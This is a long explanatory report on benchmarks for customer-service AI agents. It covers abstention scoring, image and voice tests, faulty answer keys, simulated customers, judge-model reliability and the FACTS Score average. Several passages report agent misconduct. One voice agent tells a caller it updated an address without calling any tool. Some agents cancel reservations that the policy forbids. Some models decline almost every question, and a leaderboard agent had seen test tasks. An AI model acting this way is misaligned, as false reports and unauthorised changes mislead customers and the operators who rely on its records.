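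Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it unlikely to matter, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. It is still a good reason to publish accuracy next to the net score, which would show that such a program answered nothing correctly.

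Scores are much higher now. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version without the questions that had become too easy. Its accuracy was 79% and its net score was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. Fable 5.2 didn't get 21% of questions fully right and answered about 12% wrong, so its rate is more than half. The rate helps in judging what a model does when it lacks an answer, but it isn't the chance that a given answer is false. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

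### Do models respond to the penalty?

Stating a penalty for wrong answers works only if models take it into account, and small models seem not to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. The models declined 5.5 percentage points fewer questions when the stated confidence threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although they should have declined more.

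Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But even with this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still made almost no difference (−0.8 points).

The models may have been unable to estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. To check this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but most still barely responded to it.

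The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose, so the result may not apply to the best current agents. It still means that a tester can't treat frequent refusals as a sign of good judgment without checking whether the refusal rate changes with the penalty.

Another way to test judgment is to include questions that a model should decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on questions with retrieved documents and reports separately how often they correctly decline and how often they attempt answerable questions. A model that declines everything would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. Among 20 open-weight models, larger ones answered more questions correctly but weren't significantly better at declining when they should. Across the full set of 27 models, newer ones weren't significantly better at declining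 either. With so few models, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. The six main models tested made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Apparently, they could identify some concepts as possibly invented when asked directly, but still made up meanings for them when asked to define them. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. However, models that often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline questions.

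## What changes when the input is an image or a telephone call?

In the tests described so far, the customer sends typed messages, but Dana might instead send a photo of her kettle and ask which model it is, or phone the shop from a noisy street. The main benchmarks for these two situations measure different things. FACTS Multimodal, the image test in Google DeepMind's suite, measures whether a model's statements about a picture are true. τ-Voice, the telephone version of Sierra's service test, mostly measures whether the records are correct after the agent has handled the call. A high score on one is therefore little evidence of how well a model would do on the other.

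### A locomotive and two verdicts

FACTS Multimodal has 711 public and 811 private questions, which require a model to describe scenes, read charts, identify objects or reason about what a picture shows. The model has to answer without tools.

For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked as *essential* those that a satisfactory answer needs. A judge model uses the list to check whether an answer includes enough of the essential facts and whether anything in it conflicts with the list, common knowledge or the image. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if it includes enough essential facts and has no such conflicts.

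In one example, the picture shows an orange locomotive, and the user asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The list has two essential facts: this is locomotive 2203 of the Sonora-Baja California railway, and the year is 1949. The non-essential facts include the museum where it stands and the number on its front. The model named the locomotive and the museum correctly, but wrote that the design dated from 1939 and this engine from 1945. It therefore gave one of the two essential facts, and the judge ruled that its dates contradicted the list. In the question, "introduced" could refer to the design or to this engine. The model gave a date for each, but the judge had only 1949 to compare them with.

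Cheng and colleagues set the cut-off for passing at half of the essential facts. The locomotive answer contains exactly half, but its contradictions would make it fail anyway.

A response fails the no-contradiction verdict if it contains a single mistake. One model, asked to describe a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, gave all four essential facts, including that the yellow H and I spell "hi". It still failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text on the mural, when the name is in black text below it. The signature was not an essential fact, so the model would have done better to leave it out.

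### Leaving facts out or getting them wrong

The first three percentage columns below are results from December 2025. The last two columns are the first and second minus the third, and show how often an answer failed on only one verdict.

| Model | Enough essential facts | No contradiction | Both (accuracy) | Enough facts, but a contradiction | No contradiction, but too few facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
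| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are only two points apart in accuracy, which is within the margin of error, but they tend to fail differently. When an answer failed on just one verdict, Gemini 3 Pro had usually included a false statement, while GPT-5 had more often left out too much. Grok 4 included enough essential facts almost as often as GPT-5, but it contradicted something in 68% of its answers.

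Answer length may explain part of this, since a longer answer is more likely to include the essential facts but also to include a mistake. The figures are approximate, because the judge model's verdicts only partly match those of human graders.

GPT-5's failures seem easier for a help desk to tolerate. If Dana sends a photo and gets an incomplete reply, she can ask again, but she may not notice a wrong model number until the replacement lid doesn't fit.

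A service agent could read a number in a photo and then look it up, but FACTS Multimodal doesn't test the lookup. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) and Google DeepMind launched the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which tests agents on office-type work with complex visual files.

### The same service tasks by telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 text tasks from τ²-bench into simulated phone calls: 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom. It keeps the same tools and policies. A program still compares the final records with the answer key, but it no longer searches the agent's messages for exact strings. A judge model checks them instead, because a number can be said aloud in many ways.

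A simulated user writes the customer's lines, adding an occasional "um" and writing "@" as "at", and speech software reads them aloud. In each 200-millisecond step, both sides send and receive audio, so they can talk at the same time and interrupt each other.

The voice services measure time by the amount of audio they have received, not by the clock, so the simulation can pause between steps while a slower text model chooses the customer's next action. That model receives a transcript of the agent's speech instead of the audio, so the simulated customer never mishears the agent.

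Each task comes in two versions. With *clean* audio, the customer has an American accent and there is no background noise or interruptions, though the sound is limited to phone quality. With *realistic* audio, customers have a range of accents and call from places with traffic or chatter. The line occasionally drops out, and customers cough, interrupt and speak to other people in the room.

In one realistic call, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent starts its greeting while she is still explaining why she called. A minute later, she interrupts to say she wants to deal with the jigsaw first. The agent correctly stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds. When she asks someone else to give her a moment, the agent breaks off its sentence to tell her to take her time.

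| Model | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's grok-voice-agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 passed 85% of the same tasks in text, but part of its lead over the voice models comes from reasoning at length before it replies. A voice agent that did this would leave the caller waiting in silence. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason this way, passed 54%, only three points more than the best voice model with clean audio.

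These scores are mean success rates from single trials, and Ray and colleagues repeated only the retail tasks. The best clean retail score was 71% in the main results and 68% when they pooled both runs.

### Whose accent, and which model?

Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the clean retail calls to find out what made realistic calls harder. "Turn-taking" here covers interruptions, coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people.

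| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 percentage points and that of Google's by only one. A shop that tested both models only with American voices would have found them about equally good, and might have picked the one that was much worse for customers with other accents.

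The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The accents come from speech software, not recordings of people. xAI's model also did better with all three difficulties combined than with accents alone, which is odd. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly offset the effect of accents, but with 114 retail tasks, a nine-point difference could easily be chance.

The models also differed in when they spoke. OpenAI's model responded to nearly every sound, and correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and remarks that weren't meant for it. xAI's ignored 57% of them, but it interrupted customers almost once per turn.

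Two people examined 91 failed calls on tasks that had become too hard for most voice models when text was replaced with speech, or clean audio with realistic audio. The biggest obstacle was the identity check at the start. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out, and an agent can't do the rest of the task until it finds the account.

The annotators examined 43 failures on tasks that text models passed and most voice models failed with clean audio. They attributed 13 to the agent's reasoning and 10 to its transcription. In another type of failure, an agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without having called any tool.

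τ-Voice fails a call like that because the address in the database hasn't changed, whereas FACTS Multimodal would fail an answer for the false sentence itself.

### Making the same call again

Two later benchmarks repeat each call and check more than the final records. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 213 scenarios five times each on 12 voice systems. The callers are airline customers, healthcare workers with personnel questions, and employees who need IT support.

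Seven of the systems are *cascades*, in which one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model decides what to do, and a third model reads the reply aloud. Three are *speech-to-speech* models, which process sound directly. The other two are hybrids that take in sound directly but use a separate model to speak.

A call passes on accuracy if it meets three conditions. The final database must match the answer key exactly. A judge model must find that the agent kept closely enough to the policy, the tool results and the caller's requests. Another judge must find that details such as dates, amounts and confirmation codes are correct in the audio of the agent's speech.

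The last check applies only to speech. A cascade can produce the right confirmation code as text and then mispronounce one of its letters, and the caller has no way of noticing the error.

GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that Ray and colleagues had tested, left the right records in 73.9% of calls but met all three conditions in only 46.7%. More than a third of the calls that left the right records failed at least one of the other two conditions. The model pronounced nearly every detail correctly, so most of these failures must have come from actions or statements that the policy or the records didn't support.

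*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., 2026) ran 144 scenarios five times each on five speech-to-speech models. Most scenarios are calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel platform, a healthcare office or a logistics company. In the rest, the agent guides a pedestrian through an unfamiliar city. The agent has a map and the walker's approximate position, but no tool that reports which way the walker is facing, so it must work out whether to say "keep going straight" or "turn around". It passes if the walker is at the destination when the call ends and took a reasonably direct route.

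The table shows three systems from each benchmark. The value of k is 5 for EVA-Bench and 3 for DuplexWorld, so the last two columns aren't comparable across the benchmarks.

| System | Benchmark | Mean success rate | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 | EVA-Bench | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| Cascade with Gemini 3 Flash | EVA-Bench | 49.0% | 73.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | EVA-Bench | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
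| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | DuplexWorld | 43.3% | 65.9% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | DuplexWorld | 39.8% | 63.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | DuplexWorld | 18.8% | 35.8% | 5.6% |

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the best mean score on DuplexWorld, 49.0%. Its pass^3, the share of calls it handled correctly in all three trials, was about half that. Even the two leading models, after handling a call correctly once, had only about a 50% chance of handling it correctly in both of two more trials.

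The three systems on EVA-Bench rank in opposite orders by pass^5 and by the mean, although the confidence intervals overlap. The pass^5 figures are somewhat too high because Bogavelli and colleagues use the same simplified formula as Thinkingbox-bench.

### Good manners and finished tasks

EVA-Bench grades the caller's experience separately from accuracy, using a standard for timing, brevity and progress. The most accurate system, the cascade with GPT-5.4, met that standard in only 0.7% of calls, mainly because of poor timing. When it needed a tool, callers waited more than five seconds on average for a reply. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the standard in 57% of calls.

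The opposite failure is an agent that ignores distractions such as coughs because it rarely does anything. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic ignored at least 96% of the distractions in every DuplexWorld setting and took turns reasonably well, but it passed only 1.1% of trials. Bhosale and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often an agent does less work than the task requires.

Pass rates also varied widely with the subject of the call. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 20% of the banking trials and 67% of the travel trials. Across all five models, agents misheard about one in six of the credentials callers spoke, such as the details used to verify an account.

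Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 of their scenarios with a French-accented caller, with the noise of a coffee shop, and with both. The accent lowered the cascades' task completion rate by an average of 10 percentage points, and accent and noise together lowered it by 19. A likely reason is that the language model in a cascade receives only the transcript, so it can't recover a name that the first model transcribed wrongly. Cascades that transcribed names and codes more accurately completed many more tasks.

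The French accent alone did not make any of the speech-to-speech models significantly less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with τ-Voice, where GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 11 points on retail calls with varied accents. The two tests used different accents and tasks, and the French-accent test's 90 scenarios may be too few to detect a modest drop. A company with many customers who share an accent, French or otherwise, would have to test with their voices.

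### Voice models since the spring

Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a follow-up to the paper, reports that the best score by a voice agent rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Most of the increase came from Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a voice model that reasons before it acts. The same model scored 49.0% on DuplexWorld, which suggests that Sierra's tasks don't reveal some of the remaining weaknesses.

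Artificial Analysis now runs a revised test, τ-Voice 2.0. In late November 2026, the Chinese edition of its speech leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, had these models at the top:

| Model | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% |

According to the company's Japanese-language methodology page, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, these scores aren't comparable with those from the first version. The revised test has 50 tasks in each of the three domains, and GPT-5.5 simulates the customer. The test uses only two synthetic voices, compared with seven in the original, so it probably reveals less about accents. Each score is the mean of three trials, which would be enough to calculate pass^3, but the leaderboard gives only the mean.

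GPT-Live-1 was also tested under slightly different conditions. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a model that keeps up the conversation and can delegate harder reasoning and actions to other models. In the τ-Voice run, it received extra instructions to hand the reasoning and tool calls to Astra, so the 74.5% is a score for the two models together. The simulated customer also ran in a different mode.

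Artificial Analysis also has people speak to two unidentified models and complete the same errand with each, such as booking a dental appointment. Gemini 3.8 Live made the correct final tool call in 93.2% of these conversations but passed only 30.1% of the τ-Voice 2.0 tasks. The Extended Thinking version made the correct call slightly less often, at 89.1%, and people liked it less, but it passed more than twice as many τ-Voice tasks. A dental practice could reasonably choose the plain version, which also costs about a quarter as much per hour of audio, while a shop that has to apply a returns policy over the phone would be better off with Extended Thinking.

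## How far can the answer keys, simulated users and judge models be trusted?

An agent can fail a test it should have passed if the answer key is wrong or the simulated customer asks for the wrong thing. It can also pass despite a mistake if a judge model overlooks it. On service tasks, database checks are more trustworthy than judge models. In a study that compared both with human reviewers, the database check agreed with the reviewers about four times in five, while a small judge model did little better than it would have by passing every conversation.

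### Answer keys: 24 faulty tasks out of 50

Rabanser and colleagues credit *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of which actions make agents fail on τ-bench, with finding errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, some answer keys contained a value of the wrong type or the wrong passenger details, so an agent could fail despite doing everything right. Others contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation it forbids, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. The remaining faults were vague task descriptions and past dates that made the requested change impossible.

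Princeton published results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 sound ones. The averages are:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Tasks that ended the same way in every trial | 52% | 52% |

Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. The two averages imply that agents passed about a quarter of the faulty tasks, perhaps sometimes by violating the policy.

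Calibration improved because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But discrimination hardly changed, so the agents were no better at telling their successes from their failures than they had appeared on the full test. Average consistency stayed at 52%. A wrong answer key often causes repeated success to be marked as repeated failure, and both get the same outcome consistency score.

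Faulty answer keys lower pass^k, which counts only successes. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each airline task and removed the faulty tasks in two steps. The task counts below are calculated from the published decimals.

| | All 50 tasks | 34 tasks without answer-key errors | 31 tasks also without errors in the customer's instructions |
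|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 42.4% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| pass^5 | 20.0% | 29.4% | 32.3% |

Each pass^5 figure corresponds to the same ten tasks, so this score rose only because the total number of tasks fell. This study removed 19 tasks, five fewer than Cuadron and colleagues, which suggests that careful reviewers can disagree about what counts as a fault.

Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks. Barres and colleagues used revised airline and retail tasks for τ²-bench in 2025, and Sierra made further corrections for τ³-bench in March 2026. An airline score from 2024 therefore isn't comparable with a recent one, even for the same model. The telecom tasks are less prone to this kind of error because software builds and checks them.

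### When the agent has seen the test

Even with a correct answer key, a score is unreliable if the agent has already seen the answers. On December 8, 2025, Princeton removed all results for its "few-shot" agent from the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. That agent read a file of solved examples before it started work, and the file contained tasks from the test itself. The leaderboard now includes only results from an agent without those examples.

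Princeton also encrypts the transcripts it publishes, presumably to keep them out of training data. Encryption can't protect the original τ-bench tasks, which have been public since 2024. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out a month before τ-bench. Anyone testing a current model can't do the same, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new tasks.

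### How often does the simulated customer get it wrong?

Published error rates for simulated customers range from 3.5% to 57%, largely because researchers count different things. In the original τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues blamed the customer's instructions for four failed retail trials, which were 10% of the failures but 3.5% of all 115 trials.

Barres and colleagues looked for any error by the simulated customer, whether or not it affected the result. Two annotators checked each message against the customer's instructions and general guidelines, and also looked for misused tools and unnatural replies. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

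| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Yao and colleagues' 3.5% should therefore be compared with 12%, not 40%. Even this gap could partly be chance, since the comparison is between four trials and six. The telecom customer probably makes fewer mistakes because it has a mock phone, so when the agent asks about the signal, the customer can check instead of inventing an answer.

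Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed retail conversations between a GPT-4o agent and a simulated customer, and attributed 40% of the failures to the simulated customer. That is four times the share reported in the τ-bench paper, which also covered GPT-4o on retail tasks. Their sample gave extra weight to tasks that GPT-4o rarely or never solved, and some of those may be hard because the customer's instructions are confusing.

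*SEATauBench* (2026) found that another simulator, Qwen3-235B, made critical errors in 25% of 150 English airline conversations and minor errors in a further 32%. A judge model counted the errors, so this result is less certain than the human counts.

If critical errors spoiled 12% of retail trials at random, a perfect agent would score only 36% on pass^8. But the errors probably cluster in a few badly written tasks, which would make the score higher.

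### When people play the customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 original τ-bench tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

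The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. As the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". People were also more likely to complain, for example by writing "This is ridiculous" about a fee.

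Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. That is plausible, but the people in the study were also following a script. The answer key is written on the assumption that the customer will ask for everything, so the agent fails if a participant forgets the second half of the instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined failed conversations with human participants and blamed the participant for 62% of them. Real customers can be vague or impatient, but they are less likely to forget what their problem is, so agents may succeed less often with paid participants than they would with real customers.

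Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran GPT-4o five times on retail tasks with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, making 18 in all. With US participants, GPT-4o succeeded in 31% of trials on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and in only 39% on the tasks it had solved three times out of five.

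The first result is partly due to how the tasks were selected. An agent that fails a task five times out of five has often been unlucky, and would do better on the next run whoever played the customer. This doesn't explain the second result, but three tasks per level are too few for a firm conclusion. Across all six levels, the agent succeeded in 45% of trials with US participants, not far below its 50% success rate with the simulator, which was fixed by the task selection.

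The choice of simulator can matter more than that. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks, the mean success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Many published gaps between agents are smaller than this 8.9-point difference.

A single simulated customer also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 51% of trials with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between the countries were smaller and not significant.

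Simulated users are hard to make more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it behave more like their participants, some habits moved closer to human behavior, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same.

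The study also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, participants considered 71% to be successes. Of those it marked as successes, they considered a third to be failures or only partial successes. This isn't good evidence against the answer keys, because a customer who is told that a refund is on its way can't check the database to confirm it. But the study used the uncorrected tasks, so the participants were surely right in some cases.

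### How well do the FACTS judges agree with people?

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite relies on judge models in all four of its tests. To check the judges for the grounding test, Cheng and colleagues used 320 answers that people had already graded. The published rates for one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correspond to these counts:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found the answer supported | 210 | 42 | 252 |
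| People found an unsupported claim | 35 | 33 | 68 |
| Total | 245 | 75 | 320 |

The judge agreed with people on 243 answers, or 76%. That sounds respectable, but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 252. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by *macro F1*, which gives the rarer verdict equal weight. The tester first calculates a score for each verdict:

`F1 = 2 × times both gave the verdict / (times the judge gave it + times people gave it)`

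The F1 score for "supported" is 2 × 210 / (245 + 252), or 84.5%. For "unsupported", it is 2 × 33 / (75 + 68), or 46.2%. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 65.3%. The judge that accepted everything would score 88% on "supported" and 0% on "unsupported", for a macro F1 of 44%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the unsupported answers, and most of its rejections were wrong. GPT-5, the other grounding judge, had almost the same macro F1 (65.2) but was stricter, catching 46 of the 68 unsupported answers and wrongly rejecting 69 good ones. Both are much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge in the first version of the test, which caught only ten with the original prompt.

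A model's overall score is more trustworthy than any single verdict because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out. The two judges accepted an average of 70% of these 320 answers, while people accepted 79%. If the sample is typical, the published grounding scores are several points too low. The ranking could still be right if the judges make similar errors with every model.

The image judge's macro F1 was 78.2 for finding contradictions and 72.3 for deciding whether an answer contained enough essential facts. It was too strict about completeness, rejecting 36% of the answers that people considered complete enough. The published rates imply that it accepted about 22% fewer answers as complete than people did. The best image score in December 2025, 46.9%, is therefore probably an underestimate.

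### Google's judges and Google's models

Google's models are the only judges in the memory and search tests, and they also came first in both. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's grading with that of a panel that also included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. This is reassuring, and a judge has little room for favoritism when it only has to decide whether an answer such as "Tommy Morgan" matches the answer key.

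Judges have more discretion when they score grounding. The two judges come from Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic and xAI have no judge of their own, though the first version also had a Claude judge. In the December 2025 results, the four best grounding scores went to three Gemini models and GPT-5. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, far below every Claude model on the list, so sharing a developer with a judge doesn't guarantee a high score. Publishing each judge's scores separately would show whether it favors models from its own developer.

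Adding judge models from more companies may not remove errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a judge model. Three judge models each repeated 80 or 81 of them. In some of these cases, the human graders had disagreed with each other, so the answer counted as correct may be doubtful.

A judge's error rate can also depend on which version of an agent it is grading, according to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which tested judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench. A judge validated on an earlier version may therefore need checking again.

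### A judge that agrees with itself

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) compared a judge model with the database check on 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench. The agents were based on gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. The judge, also gpt-4.1-mini, read each transcript twice without the answer key or the policy. Its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but its final verdict matched the database check on only 56.2% of conversations.

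| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Database check passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Database check failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 96% of the conversations. If it had passed them all, it would still have matched the database check on 53%. Much of its consistency could also come from passing nearly everything, because a judge that passed a random 96% of conversations on each run would repeat its verdict about 92% of the time.

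*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of chance agreement. It is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. For this table it is about 0.07. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) found a kappa of 0.09 between a judge and a programmatic check on 99 retail conversations, although the two agreed on 74% of them.

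To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations with access to the policy and the agent's tool calls, but without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11, they found that the agent had changed the database when it should have changed nothing, for instance by cancelling a reservation when the policy didn't allow it.

The table includes a much simpler grader, called the write check here. It records only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The percentages are estimates for all 2,160 conversations.

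| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the task was handled correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Write check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

Passing every conversation would have given 57% agreement. The stronger judge's agreement was much higher, but only without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good conversations.

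The database check's 82% is close to the 84% agreement between the two annotators before they discussed their differences, so a grader could hardly be expected to do much better. The check still failed nine of the 55 conversations in which the annotators found nothing wrong, so even with corrected answer keys it seems to fail some good service.

The write check's perfect record on forbidden changes is less impressive because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, which is what the check looks for. The check missed 25 conversations in which the agent made a needed change but got its content or timing wrong.

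Judging whether the agent had followed the policy was harder. Assuming that agents always comply would have matched people's verdicts 69% of the time. The small judge matched them 67% of the time, the database check 65%, the write check 60%, and gpt-5.6 Sol with the policy only 46%. Agreement between the two annotators was also low, with a kappa of 0.31. These results are a reason for caution about any violation rate from a judge model, including Princeton's compliance scores.

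Im also had a model check each change before the agent made it, which didn't significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. In one conversation, the checking model rejected a valid order change five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. It received only the first 800 characters of the tool result, and the order's status was at character 950. Anyone using a judge model should therefore check what text it receives.

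Live conversations have no answer key, so Im suggests that companies specify for each type of request whether the database should change, then run the write check alongside a judge. This takes little effort, but a shop would have to define the types narrowly, because Dana's refund request should change the database 12 days after delivery but not 40 days after.

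## What does an average score hide that a single test shows?

Even if judge models graded every answer correctly, a score that combines several tests could still mislead a buyer. The FACTS Score is the plain mean of a model's accuracy on four tests:

`FACTS Score = (grounding + images + memory + search) / 4`

The score can therefore rise while a model gets worse at the one task a company needs. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the suite with 68.8, up from 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was less accurate than the older model when answering from a supplied document.

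### One rise, four changes

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change | Effect on the FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 74.2 | 69.0 | −5.2 | −1.3 |
| Images | 46.9 | 46.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Memory | 63.2 | 76.4 | +13.2 | +3.3 |
| Search | 63.9 | 83.8 | +19.9 | +5.0 |

The whole gain came from memory and search. The drop on images is well within the margin of error, but the drop on grounding is unlikely to be due to chance, since each grounding score has a margin of only about two points.

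Gemini 3 Pro failed 31.0% of the grounding questions, compared with 25.8% for the older model. One unsupported claim fails an answer, so the newer model may have failed more often just because it wrote longer answers. A shop whose agent answers mainly from its returns policy would still have had reason to test the new model before switching.

An average can also make two very different models look alike. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 51.3 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 52.0, a gap within the margin of error. Their scores were also close on images and search. But Claude scored 62.1 on grounding to o3's 36.2, and 30.6 on memory to o3's 57.1. In the average, Claude's 25.9-point lead on grounding nearly cancels its 26.5-point deficit on memory.

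Part of Claude's deficit may come from declining to answer, which an older Claude model often did on SimpleQA Verified. Claude would be a much better choice than the other model for a help desk that wants answers from its own documents.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

All four tests count equally in the formula, but those with a wide spread of scores have much more influence on the ranking and can determine it. If every model scores about the same on a test, that test can hardly change the order.

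One way to measure a test's influence is to calculate its covariance with the FACTS Score, which shows how far the two rise and fall together across models:

`share of variation = covariance(test, FACTS Score) / (4 × variance of FACTS Score)`

The shares for the four tests add up to 1, apart from rounding. For the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, they are:

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Share of variation in the FACTS Score |
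|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15.8 | 76.4 | 48% |
| Grounding | 29.3 | 74.2 | 25% |
| Images | 17.7 | 46.9 | 16% |
| Search | 60.0 | 83.8 | 10% |

Memory accounts for about half of the variation, while search, the only test in which the model calls a tool, accounts for a tenth. This makes the FACTS Score a questionable guide for choosing an agent, which will usually be able to look things up. The score particularly disadvantages small models, which tend to recall fewer facts. GPT-5 mini scored only 16.0 on memory but 67.9 on search, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.9.

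Google DeepMind could give the tests equal influence by rescaling their scores to have the same spread. But unlike with a plain mean, each model's score would then depend on which other models were on the list, and adding one very weak model could change every model's score.

### A ranking for a document assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that searches for information and answers from documents. It doesn't need the assistant to interpret photos or answer from memory, so it averages only the grounding and search scores.

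| New rank | Model | Grounding | Search | Average of the two | FACTS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
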